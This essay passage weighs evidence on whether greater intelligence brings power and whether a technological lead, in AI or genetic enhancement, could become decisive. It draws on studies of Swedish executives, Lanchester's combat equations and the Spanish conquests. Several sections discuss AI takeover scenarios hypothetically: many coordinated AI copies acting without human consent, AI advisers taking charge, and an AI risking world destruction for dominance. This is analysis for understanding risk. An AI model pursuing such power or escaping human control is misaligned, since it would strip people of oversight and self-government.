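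Doctors may not want to be politicians. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* could partly allow for such preferences because its data included everyone's occupation. The data covered 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above 10 billion kronor, or $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92% in the psychologist's interview and earned more than 99.9%.

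Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait helps to predict who becomes a chief executive. The interview had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%, so one centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them had gone into management, more than a hundred for every man who ran a large company, so most men who had the right traits and seemed interested in the career never got to the top.

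Their pay is even harder to explain by ability. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits. A small difference in talent may be worth a great deal in a very large company, as with Rosen's superstars. If so, the relevant talent is mostly something other than the traits the army measured at age 18.

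These figures come from one country, and other methods give higher numbers. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* places about half of American leaders in the top 1% of ability, from 20.6% of members of the House of Representatives to 90.1% of academics who attended the World Economic Forum in Davos. But it infers ability from whether they attended universities with very high average test scores, and family connections can help people get into both such universities and high office. Adams and colleagues, who had the men's own scores, found that only 17% of large-company chief executives were in the top 4%.

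That last figure also means that men in the top 4% for intelligence were about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company. Based on the study's numbers, roughly 150 of the 1.3 million men were such chief executives, so the chance was about one in 9,000 for the average man and one in 2,000 for a man in the top 4%. High intelligence was a real advantage, but almost all the men who had it never gained this kind of power.

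### Ability among the highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the same army test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to Linköping University (2023), the top 1% earned twice as much as the average man in the next 2%.

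One explanation is the Matthew effect, in which success breeds success. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog commentary on the study, describes Denrell and Liu's simulation of the effect. When the effect is strong, the most successful participants are less skilled on average than the moderately successful. Highly skilled participants are rare and would have done well anyway, so good luck adds little to their results. Most of the top places go to the luckiest of the many moderately skilled participants.

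The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, though. Terviö (2023), in a preliminary draft titled *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same comparison for men in Finland, whose army runs a similar test. The results closely match the Swedish ones for the lower 90% of earners, but above that level average ability in Finland keeps rising, and does so faster towards the top. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average cognitive score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö considers several explanations for the difference between the countries, including differences in how business owners report their income and in how hard future top earners tried on the test, but finds none convincing.

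Even a real plateau would not refute the first premise, which is about how successful able people become. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked instead at the ability of people who had already succeeded. Suppose that ten men in a thousand are exceptionally able and each has a 10% chance of reaching the top income group, while the other 990 each have a 1% chance. About one exceptional man and ten ordinary ones would reach it, so the top group would look ordinary even though exceptional ability had multiplied a man's chances by ten.

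In Terviö's data, average earnings rise with cognitive ability across the whole range, slightly more steeply at the top. Between the ages of 35 and 45, men in the top 1% for cognitive ability had wages in the top 1% of all Finnish wage earners in 11% of years. The average rate for all wage earners is 1% by definition, though it is probably higher for middle-aged men. A very high income is thus several times more likely for men with very high ability, but still unlikely.

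### Mathematically precocious children

The army tests cannot separate the most able people from one another, because everyone in the top 4% gets the highest score. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people, avoids this problem. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* reports that most participants took the SAT, a university entrance exam, at about age 12 or 13. The exam is too hard for most children of that age, so it can distinguish the very able from the extraordinarily able.

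*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people about four decades after they scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By then, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These rates are far above those of the general population, though only about 38 of the 1,650 were top executives.

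Another group scored in the top 0.01%, and *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed 380 of them for 20 years. When many of them had reached 50, *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) compared 334 people with this level of ability with 525 former doctoral students from top science and engineering programmes. Both groups had achieved an extraordinary amount, and about as much as each other. A couple of hours of testing at age 12 therefore identified future high achievers about as well as top universities did with ten more years of work to look at.

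*Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, which argues for better education of gifted children, claims there is no apparent point at which more aptitude stops mattering. It reports that gifted students whose talents are fully developed earn doctorates, patents and tenure at two to eight times the usual rate. The evidence for this is strongest in science, though, and a patent does not give its inventor authority over other people.

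### Nations

Extra intelligence might do much more for a group than for any of its members. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that an individual's IQ is only modestly related to income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. Jones makes the full case in *Hive Mind* (2015). As a rough guide, one IQ point is associated with about 1% higher pay for an individual and about 6% higher income per person for a country. Over a gap of 15 points, that compounds to about 16% higher pay for the individual and 140% higher income per person for the country.

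If both figures reflected cause and effect, about five-sixths of what a country gains would come from the intelligence of other people. Jones suggests that more intelligent populations save more, cooperate better, support better economic policies and can do O-ring work, in which one worker's mistake ruins everybody's product. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who gained little from inventing the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

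Experiments partly support the claim about cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains in any round by betraying the other, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. Jones (2008) pooled experiments from many universities and found that students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in other ways too, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) split their participants into groups by their scores on a reasoning test. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but with practice, cooperation rose in the high-scoring groups and fell in the low-scoring ones.

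The national data are much weaker than these experiments. Many comparisons rely on average IQs compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who listed 185 countries in 2002 but had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from the scores of neighbouring countries. They also put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, whereas a systematic review by Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) put it at about 80. International school tests are more reliable, and Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann have found that scores on them also predict economic growth. Bad data alone therefore probably do not explain the relationship, but its size is uncertain.

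Prosperity can also raise test scores, through schooling, nutrition and health. In Terviö's data, Finnish men born in 1962 averaged 5.05 on their army's nine-point scale, and men born about 13 years later averaged 5.87, an increase of about six IQ points. Genes cannot have changed that much in 13 years. Institutions matter a great deal too, and a country with a high average IQ can stay poor under a bad government. North and South Korea had one population and one culture until 1945, and the South now has a far higher income per person.

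If Jones is even partly right, the gains from intelligence spread widely. A gifted employee makes colleagues more productive, and a gifted inventor enriches a country. A few genetically enhanced people in a large population would then add to everyone's income without gaining much power over the rest. Power would shift more if one state enhanced its whole population and its rivals did not, or if one owner controlled an entire workforce of AI systems and kept all the gains that would normally spread to others.

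### Humans and other apes

Humans' power over chimpanzees is the usual example of intelligence bringing overwhelming power. Humans decide whether the remaining few hundred thousand chimpanzees keep their forests. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise similar in structure.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich replies that individual intelligence explains little of this. He argues that humans dominate because each generation learns from the one before, building up useful knowledge that no single person could have worked out. Henrich draws on experiments by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but they succeeded about twice as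 often as either species of ape on social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching somebody else.

Henrich also describes what happens to intelligent adults who lack local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they didn't prepare it properly, which can leave it poisonous. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

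But chimpanzees that grow up among humans do not learn to farm or read, so the ability to absorb culture is itself a difference between the two species. It is also a cognitive ability under the definition used here, which includes learning. Suppose each generation of some species invents one new technique and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The number of techniques then levels off at

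1 / (1 − *r*).

A species that passes on half of its knowledge ends up with two techniques, while one that passes on 90% ends up with ten, and one that passes on 99% with a hundred. A modest improvement in learning can therefore have a large effect, as small differences in reliability do over a long chain of steps. Henrich's account is compatible with the first premise in this respect. However, a species at 99% needs about 69 generations to get halfway to its hundred techniques, which for humans is roughly 1,700 years.

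Culture also makes the comparison between humans and chimpanzees a poor guide to gaps between humans and AI, or between ordinary and enhanced people. Chimpanzees can't read our books, but ordinary people can use what a genius discovers, and AI systems learn from text that humans wrote. A more capable group would therefore start with roughly the same knowledge as everyone else. To gain an advantage like the one humans have over chimpanzees, it would have to add to that knowledge much faster and either keep its discoveries secret or make discoveries that others could not understand.

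### Chess with missing pieces

The more capable side often starts with fewer resources. Chess players can test how far skill makes up for this by having the stronger player begin without some pieces. A pawn is conventionally worth one point, a knight three, a rook five and a queen nine.

Chess programs were already better than the best humans when handicap matches between them became popular. In 2007 the program Rybka started every game a pawn down against grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won 5½–2½. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, 2½–1½ with a different small handicap in each game. But in 2020 Komodo played without a knight against grandmaster David Smerdon, whom it would have beaten easily in an equal game, and lost 5–1.

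Later programs moved that limit. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has special versions trained for games in which it starts without a knight or without its queen. Most chess programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly. This works poorly from a losing position, because every move loses against perfect play. The special versions keep the game complicated and take advantage of human mistakes. The knight-odds version has beaten strong grandmasters in fast games, and the queen-odds version beats many amateurs.

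Part of the change since 2020 therefore came from fitting the program's play to fallible opponents rather than from more intelligence in general. Time also matters, because humans make more mistakes in fast games. Some handicaps are still too large for any amount of skill to overcome. For example, any competent player with a king and two rooks can beat a perfect player who has only a king.

Intelligence is probably more of an advantage in chess than in politics in some ways, because both players see the entire board, nobody can bring in allies, and the rules bind the winner and the loser equally. It may be less of an advantage in other ways, since a clever chess player cannot invent a new piece. Noughts and crosses is so simple that any adult can learn to draw against a perfect opponent, while politics offers far more possible moves than chess. But having more moves helps the more intelligent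 side only if it can tell which of them will work, and that often depends on what other people will do.

### Authority and trust

Patel thinks people who worry about superintelligence generalize too much from games. Diplomacy and Go reward strategic reasoning by design, whereas power in real life comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Physicists are better at abstract reasoning than most politicians, but they do not run the world. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and it gives its president a great deal of authority.

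Patel argues that companies are making AI systems more capable by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that this kind of ability is not strongly correlated with power. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have the skills and drives of a successful politician. But he expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he considers more likely than a single AI outwitting the world.

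The Swedish data fit the part of this argument about people. Chief executives and politicians differ from other able men mainly in qualities that an interviewer could see and that colleagues or voters might trust. But Patel's forecast offers limited comfort, because if automated companies outcompeted all others, most wealth could end up with their owners even if no AI tricked anybody. Customers would have given the owners that power gradually by buying from their companies, and courts by upholding their property rights.

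*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* explains how granted power works, as opposed to inherent power such as strength or skill. A rich person's power depends on banks and companies that respond to a particular signature or password, and a king's depends on people who accept his descent. The essay calls this "keyholder" power, because the world contains locks that only certain people can open. Almost anything can serve as a key. For example, a talent for golf is useless for governing, but it can help a man gain the trust of other rich people because it shows them that he has had money and free time.

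In computing, *privilege escalation* means gaining rights on a system that its owner did not intend to grant, as when someone with an ordinary account uses a flaw to take control of the whole machine. The essay proposes that intelligence works similarly in society. A very intelligent person may gain power that nobody meant to give them, for instance by inventing a new weapon or talking a guard into opening a locked door.

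People who are already powerful have a large advantage, however, because power usually grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. A brilliant investor who starts with $10,000 and earns 20% a year would need about 86 years to catch up with a dull heir who starts with $1 billion and earns 5%. Someone who starts with little usually needs a sudden jump as well as faster growth to gain great power within a lifetime.

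The essay argues that a sufficiently superior intelligence could make such a jump, but gives reasons for doubt. It says it is unclear whether any individual in history has gained power as suddenly and completely as a superintelligence would in the scenarios that people fear. Humans overturned the previous order among animals, but the other animals had no bank accounts or passwords to protect them. As people put more of the world behind better locks, escalation may get harder. The essay also suggests that both sides of the debate may be biased. Political leaders know how much their power depends on keys and may underestimate what an extremely intelligent outsider could do, while the self-taught researchers who warn about AI may overestimate what intelligence can do without keys.

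### AI systems that form their own group

A reader of Patel's essay objected that humans need authority because their abilities are spread among different people. A genius in physics may understand nothing about politics, and a president may not know what physics makes possible, so a project that needs both people depends on somebody who can bring them together. One AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. It could also run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which might pursue a shared goal without a leader they had to trust.

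If this is right, AI could gain the advantages that Jones attributes to intelligent nations without having to persuade a nation to cooperate. That would weaken Patel's argument considerably, since authority and trust are scarce among humans partly because humans have different interests and cannot inspect one another's minds. But copies cannot replace every kind of granted power. They need computers and electricity, which somebody owns, and they cannot sign a binding contract unless a legal system allows it. A thousand copies may also share a blind spot and all miss a mistake that a mixed group of humans would have caught.

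Whether the copies would need human consent depends on what they could do for themselves. As long as humans run the power stations, they have some leverage because they can stop cooperating. A group of AI systems that controlled enough robots to supply its own needs would have inherent power in the essay's sense.

### Gaps larger than any among humans

All the evidence about earners and executives comes from within the human range of intelligence. A weak correlation between intelligence and power within that range may only mean that other things vary more. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, because almost all of them are tall, but a team of men of average height would lose badly to any professional team.

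A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let power be the sum of ability, with a standard deviation of 1, and everything else that helps, such as family, luck and charm, with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between ability and power is then

1 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32.

Someone two standard deviations above the mean in ability, and average in everything else, would have more power than about 74% of people, which is roughly the modest advantage that the Swedish data show. Someone ten standard deviations above the mean, and otherwise average, would have more power than 99.9% of people. Intelligence would therefore give a very large advantage to anyone far outside the ordinary range, even though it would matter little among ordinary people.

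The conclusion assumes that each additional unit of ability keeps adding the same amount of power. Nobody has tested this beyond the human range, where IQ stops having a clear meaning. Extra ability might add less and less power once the remaining obstacles are barriers set up by other people, or it might suddenly add much more if it allowed an agent to do without other people. The data on humans cannot show which would happen. They are evidence against the first premise as it applies to small gaps between individuals, which are what the studies measured.

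## When a technological lead becomes military or political dominance

The second premise is that others do not catch up before the leader uses the gap. Even an enormous gap in ability would do little lasting harm if everyone else closed it within a week. How long a leader needs depends on its aim. A company might win a market in a year, while a state that wants to rule the world has to defeat or deter everyone who objects.

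Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on his book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The standard changes over time, because a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Actors without a decisive advantage can still do great harm. For example, an AI could wreck civilisation in an attack that also destroyed the AI.

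A technological lead can last for years without being decisive. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. One of KatjaGrace's readers thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world, by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third added that a government would probably refuse a 50-50 gamble between ruling the world and destruction, but that an AI with a different attitude to risk might accept it.

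Bostrom's historical examples suggest that leading technology projects are usually between a few months and a few years ahead of their nearest competitor. Whether that lead is enough for dominance depends on how abruptly the technology improves. If the final stage takes the leader a week and the follower is a month behind, the leader will finish that stage before the follower starts it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote part of the same notes, expects small groups to lose their lead. New technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely, and because the rest of the world does far more research than any one group. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A thousandfold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces,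 which could confiscate what it had built. This is less reassuring now that AI companies have grown. One that spent $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold increase to match the output of Christiano's hypothetical team.

Christiano also described how a small group could gain a decisive advantage. If one resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company holding it could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. He thought this unlikely, partly because people who expected this would bid for the resource beforehand.

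### How far quality makes up for numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations describing how numbers and fighting ability combine in battle. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, set out two versions. In the first, every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of blue and red soldiers still fighting, and let *b* and *r* be the rates at which one blue and one red soldier put enemies out of action. Then

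d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *bB* d*B* = *rR* d*R*. It follows that *bB*² − *rR*² stays the same throughout the battle, so blue wins if

*bB*² > *rR*².

Under Lanchester's square law, doubling the effectiveness of each soldier doubles a force's strength, but doubling the number of soldiers quadruples it, because the extra soldiers inflict losses and also give the enemy more targets.

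Suppose 500 soldiers fight 1,000. The squares of these numbers are 250,000 and 1,000,000, so each soldier in the smaller force must be four times as effective to make the fight even. If they are only three times as effective, the smaller force is wiped out and √(1,000,000 − 3 × 250,000) = 500 of its opponents survive.

The second version applies when soldiers can fight only one on one, as in a narrow pass. Strength is then proportional to numbers, not to their square, and the 500 need only be twice as effective. Johnson and MacKay illustrate the difference with two battles in the American West. In 1866 about 2,000 Sioux warriors surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year about 1,000 Sioux attacked 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians behind a ring of wagons. The attackers came up a narrow ravine where only those in front could shoot, and withdrew after several hours.

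Real battles seldom follow the square law closely. Johnson and MacKay concede that the evidence for it is scant and that most results look more like the linear version, since an outnumbered force takes cover or chooses ground where the enemy cannot use its numbers. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of success in two sets of historical battles. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) found that losses in the American Civil War depended on how many soldiers each side got into action. A small but very capable force is therefore at less of a disadvantage than the square law implies, though it still has to make up for its smaller numbers.

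AI could also help a country build more weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that once robots can build robots, industrial output might double every few years or even months. If a country's stock of drones doubles every three months, starting a year before a rival gives it 16 times as many. Even if the drones are identical, that makes it 16 times as strong under the linear law and 256 times as strong under the square law. Even a short lead could therefore be decisive if production grew this fast and the rival could neither buy drones elsewhere nor bomb the factories.

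### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is the usual precedent for a small group overpowering a large society, and *If Anyone Builds It* cites it too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, argues for the precedent in detail in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and defeated a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, but he returned and captured it the next year. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, from opponents who sometimes had more cannons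 than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even with a modest advantage, little knowledge of the region and fighting within its own ranks. He doubts that equipment alone explains such conquests. He thinks that 500 local warriors given Cortés's weapons and trained to use them would not have conquered Mexico, and guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests in places such as the Canary Islands.

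To match 100,000 warriors alone, each of Cortés's 500 men would have had to be 200 times as effective as an opponent under Lanchester's linear law and 40,000 times as effective under his square law. But by the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. About 99% of his army was local, and the two sides may have been similar in size.

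Historians and archaeologists treat these allies as central to the conquest. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without groups that saw a chance to overturn the existing order. The most important was the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It first fought the Spaniards, then gave them food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

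Carballo also explains why the allies took such a risk. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the places it conquered but left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to expect similar treatment from Spain, but Spain began to rule directly. They negotiated some self-government for the rest of the century, but the empire they had helped to create was far more intrusive than the Aztec empire they had fought.

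Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find allies too. A war that brought an AI to power might look like a war between groups of humans, one of which had AI advisers, and the advisers might end up in charge. This is reasonable, but it changes what the precedent is evidence for. Cortés still needed other people, and he got most of his strength from those who chose to join him and misjudged the consequences. The danger from an AI that rose the same way would depend on how divided people were and how well they understood it, as well as on its abilities.

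Matthew Barnett raised the other main objection in a comment on the post, arguing that smallpox and other diseases from Europe were the main reason for the Spanish victories. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answered that even if the population had fallen by 90%, a small group would still have conquered a society a thousand times its size, rather than ten thousand times. Barnett thought this wrongly assumed that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. If most people are dead or sick, including the commanders, the survivors may be unable to organise any defence.

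The timing of the smallpox epidemic partly supports Kokotajlo. It reached the Aztecs after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and allied with Tlaxcala, and Kokotajlo put the deaths at that stage nearer to 50% than 90%. He added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption" but withdrew it after reading three long histories, and he writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that further reading had not changed his overall opinion. But the epidemic struck before the final siege of Tenochtitlan, so nobody can tell whether Cortés would have won without it.

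The Portuguese case is important because disease did not help Albuquerque. But his achievement was also more limited, since he captured ports and did not conquer the great empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals. *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, above all, to Europeans' deference towards powerful states elsewhere. These expeditions mostly lacked the new tactics and armies that had transformed war within Europe.

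Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases and says the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The Spanish did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. The technological gap may also have been wider than Kokotajlo allows, since the Aztecs had no iron weapons or warhorses and had never faced either.

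None of these conquests involved a known gap in intelligence, so they are better evidence about timing than about intelligence. Cortés conquered the Aztecs in a little over two years, much less time than they would have needed to breed horses and learn to make steel. The Incas had longer, and they did learn to fight the Spanish. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. But by then the Spanish held the capital and had many local supporters, and he could not drive them out.

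### Using technology well

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the way armies use their forces matters more than numbers or technology alone. Since the First World War, firepower has been so lethal that troops in the open quickly die. Successful armies therefore spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and hold reserves far behind the front. Biddle calls this the "modern system".

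In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with these methods, although they had no great technological advantage. In July 1944, near Caen in France, the British attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through a deep, well-prepared defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition against Iraq lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle attributes this low loss rate to advanced weapons combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, that left troops exposed to those weapons. On this view, better technology helps mainly against armies that cannot use the modern system.

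A state could lead in AI and still lose if its army used the technology badly, which weakens any forecast that counts only who has the better machines. But choosing where to move and when to attack is partly a cognitive skill, so a more capable agent might gain more by using ordinary weapons better than by inventing new ones. Armies adopt the modern system slowly because thousands of people have to learn to act independently under fire. A fleet of autonomous drones could receive the same skill in a software update, if someone had developed and tested it.

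### How quickly rivals copy AI

A technology can spread by sale, theft or independent discovery, and AI spreads easily in several of these ways. Researchers publish methods and change employers, and anyone who obtains a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it on suitable computers. A reader of KatjaGrace's notes observed that a state that wants to cheat on an agreement to share nuclear technology must build its own reactors, while one that wants its own AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

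Even a stolen model may take time to use. Bostrom thinks a project that had been following a different approach would need months to switch to the leader's. One reader asked why the project couldn't just run the leader's code. Another reader answered that a follower might spend a while believing its own approach would win, and that code written for one set of computers might not suit another.

One can estimate the speed of copying by comparing the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with *open-weight* models, which anybody can download. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months on its capabilities index. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to eight months. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best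 American models by an average of seven months since 2023. These lags are much shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted 49 months.

A lag in months does not directly measure a gap in capability, however. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, a follower that is *m* months behind can complete tasks

2^(*m*/*d*)

times shorter. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lag means tasks about 1.7 times shorter, and an eight-month lag means tasks four times shorter. If progress sped up so that the doubling time was one month, the same eight-month lag would make the ratio 256. Rivals could copy just as quickly as before and still fall much further behind. Feedback loops in AI research therefore matter to the second premise as well as the first.

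The published lags may also understate the real ones. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders cannot include those models in their comparisons. A follower may match the leader on common tests sooner than on long, unfamiliar tasks such as breaking into a well-defended network. And even if a follower had the same model, it could run only a tenth as many copies if it had a tenth of the computers.

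In cybersecurity, the lag between closed and open-weight models also gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can let defenders use it first. Suppose an open-weight model gains the same ability four months later, but a hospital takes six months to install the repairs. The hospital is then exposed for two months, regardless of which AI company is ahead.

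### Genetic enhancement and the arms race dispute

Genetic enhancement would spread very differently, because a child born in 2027 will not turn 18 until 2045, and clinics offering a new procedure to many parents would be easy to notice. TsviBT, whose estimates of possible IQ gains appear earlier, expects several versions of the technology to be in use at once, with some parents choosing large changes and others only reducing the risk of disease. Much of the variation in intelligence would remain outside anyone's control. TsviBT thinks the likely result is a continuous range of abilities rather than two separate castes.

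Strong genetic enhancement might not be limited to the rich. TsviBT guesses that it could eventually cost between $5,000 and $25,000 per embryo, roughly the price of ordinary IVF. Without subsidies, that would still exclude much of the world's population. But money buys less of an advantage in genetic enhancement than in AI, because each child has only one brain, however rich the parents are.

The LessWrong commenter who raised the possibility of an arms race thought these points missed what governments might do. The commenter argued that people should release a technology only if they are ready for their worst enemies to have it, and gave Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, as an example. TsviBT replied that each trait needs its own polygenic score, so to breed for obedience Kim would need a score that worked in the Korean population, and geneticists and psychologists willing to develop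 it. The commenter answered that a state could steal the expertise by hacking or spying, or hire former employees, and that the important question was how many months a country could keep its lead before other nuclear-armed countries copied it.

TsviBT wanted historical comparisons with other things states had done for similar reasons, and said that discussions of this subject tend to stall because nobody knows what governments would do. TsviBT also regarded widespread horror of eugenics as useful because it gives people the political will to stop states from controlling reproduction. The commenter expected a race, once begun, to continue until further spending brought very little benefit.

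A government could select much more intensively than parents would. The commenter imagined choosing one man from a million embryos and using him as a donor for the next generation. By the commenter's formula, he would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, assuming a perfect genetic score. With the 2024 score, which explained 12% of the variation, the expected gain is about 18 IQ points, and his children with average mothers would inherit about half of it. Each further round would take 12 to 18 years, depending on the donors' ages.

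If rivals copied such a programme within months, it would give almost no military advantage. A rival that started six months later would see its first enhanced generation grow up six months later. In AI, by contrast, a six-month lead could include an entire generation of models. So the commenter may be right that states would race, and the race could do terrible harm to the children and to parents' freedom, without giving any state a decisive advantage. A programme that stayed secret for twenty years would be more dangerous, but the state would have to hide a very large number of unusual children.

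### Sharing, restricting or slowing down

One response to a dangerous lead is to give more people access to the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the supply chain for computer chips across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. TsviBT similarly hopes for cheap genetic enhancement. Wide access makes it harder for one company or government to rule everybody else, and lets outsiders check what the technology can do.

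Sharing the technology also arms people who want to cause destruction. If one person in a million would release an engineered disease, a tool available to 100 million people reaches about a hundred of them. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how easy it is to defend against such attacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that swarms of drones currently cost much less to build than to stop. Protection against new diseases requires slow physical work, such as stockpiling masks and installing equipment that disinfects the air. It is therefore safer to share a model that helps mainly with medicine or accounting than one that can design weapons, though a general-purpose system may do all of these.

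Restricting access keeps dangerous abilities away from most criminals but leaves those abilities with the few organisations that have the most power. These organisations could use a temporary lead to secure scarce minerals, obtain very broad patents or influence regulations, so that later competitors never catch up. Governments might also take over leading projects. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book pointed out that nationalising a few famous laboratories is easier than finding and banning every small one, which encourages governments to join the race. A rival state that expected to be shut out permanently might attack while it still had a chance of winning.

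Partial restrictions avoid some of this. A company could give defenders early access, sell a version that refuses dangerous requests, and let independent inspectors examine the full model. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a defender, and thieves could take the weights. The protection would also last only until competitors developed the same ability, which by the estimates above may take less than a year.

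Slowing development by agreement would give institutions and defences more time without leaving the leader so far ahead. But a leader that slows down alone gives up its advantage to competitors that may be less careful, and a follower has little reason to accept a pause that keeps it in second place. Each side also has to be able to check that the other is complying. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms are not, and they reduce the amount of hardware a secret project needs.

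The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly over who would be in charge. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted in the United Nations, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. An agreement on AI would face the same problem if one country or company expected the supervising body to serve its rivals.

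By early October 2026, AI companies had made voluntary commitments and the United States and China had agreed to hold talks, but no binding agreement limited how fast anyone could develop more capable systems. The main protection against a decisive lead was still that competitors were close behind, and that protection would weaken if progress became too fast for followers to copy.

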